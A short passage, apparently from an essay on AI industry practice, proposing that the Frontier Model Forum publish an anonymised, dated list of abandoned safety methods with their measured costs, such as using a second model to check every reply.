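The Frontier Model Forum could reduce the embarrassment by publishing a joint list that didn't name the company behind each failure. An entry might say that two members had tried having a second model check every reply, and that both gave it up because it doubled their serving costs. The Forum has so few members that people would still guess which two. Each entry would also need a date and the measured cost, since a method too expensive for every member in 2025 might be affordable for one by 2027.
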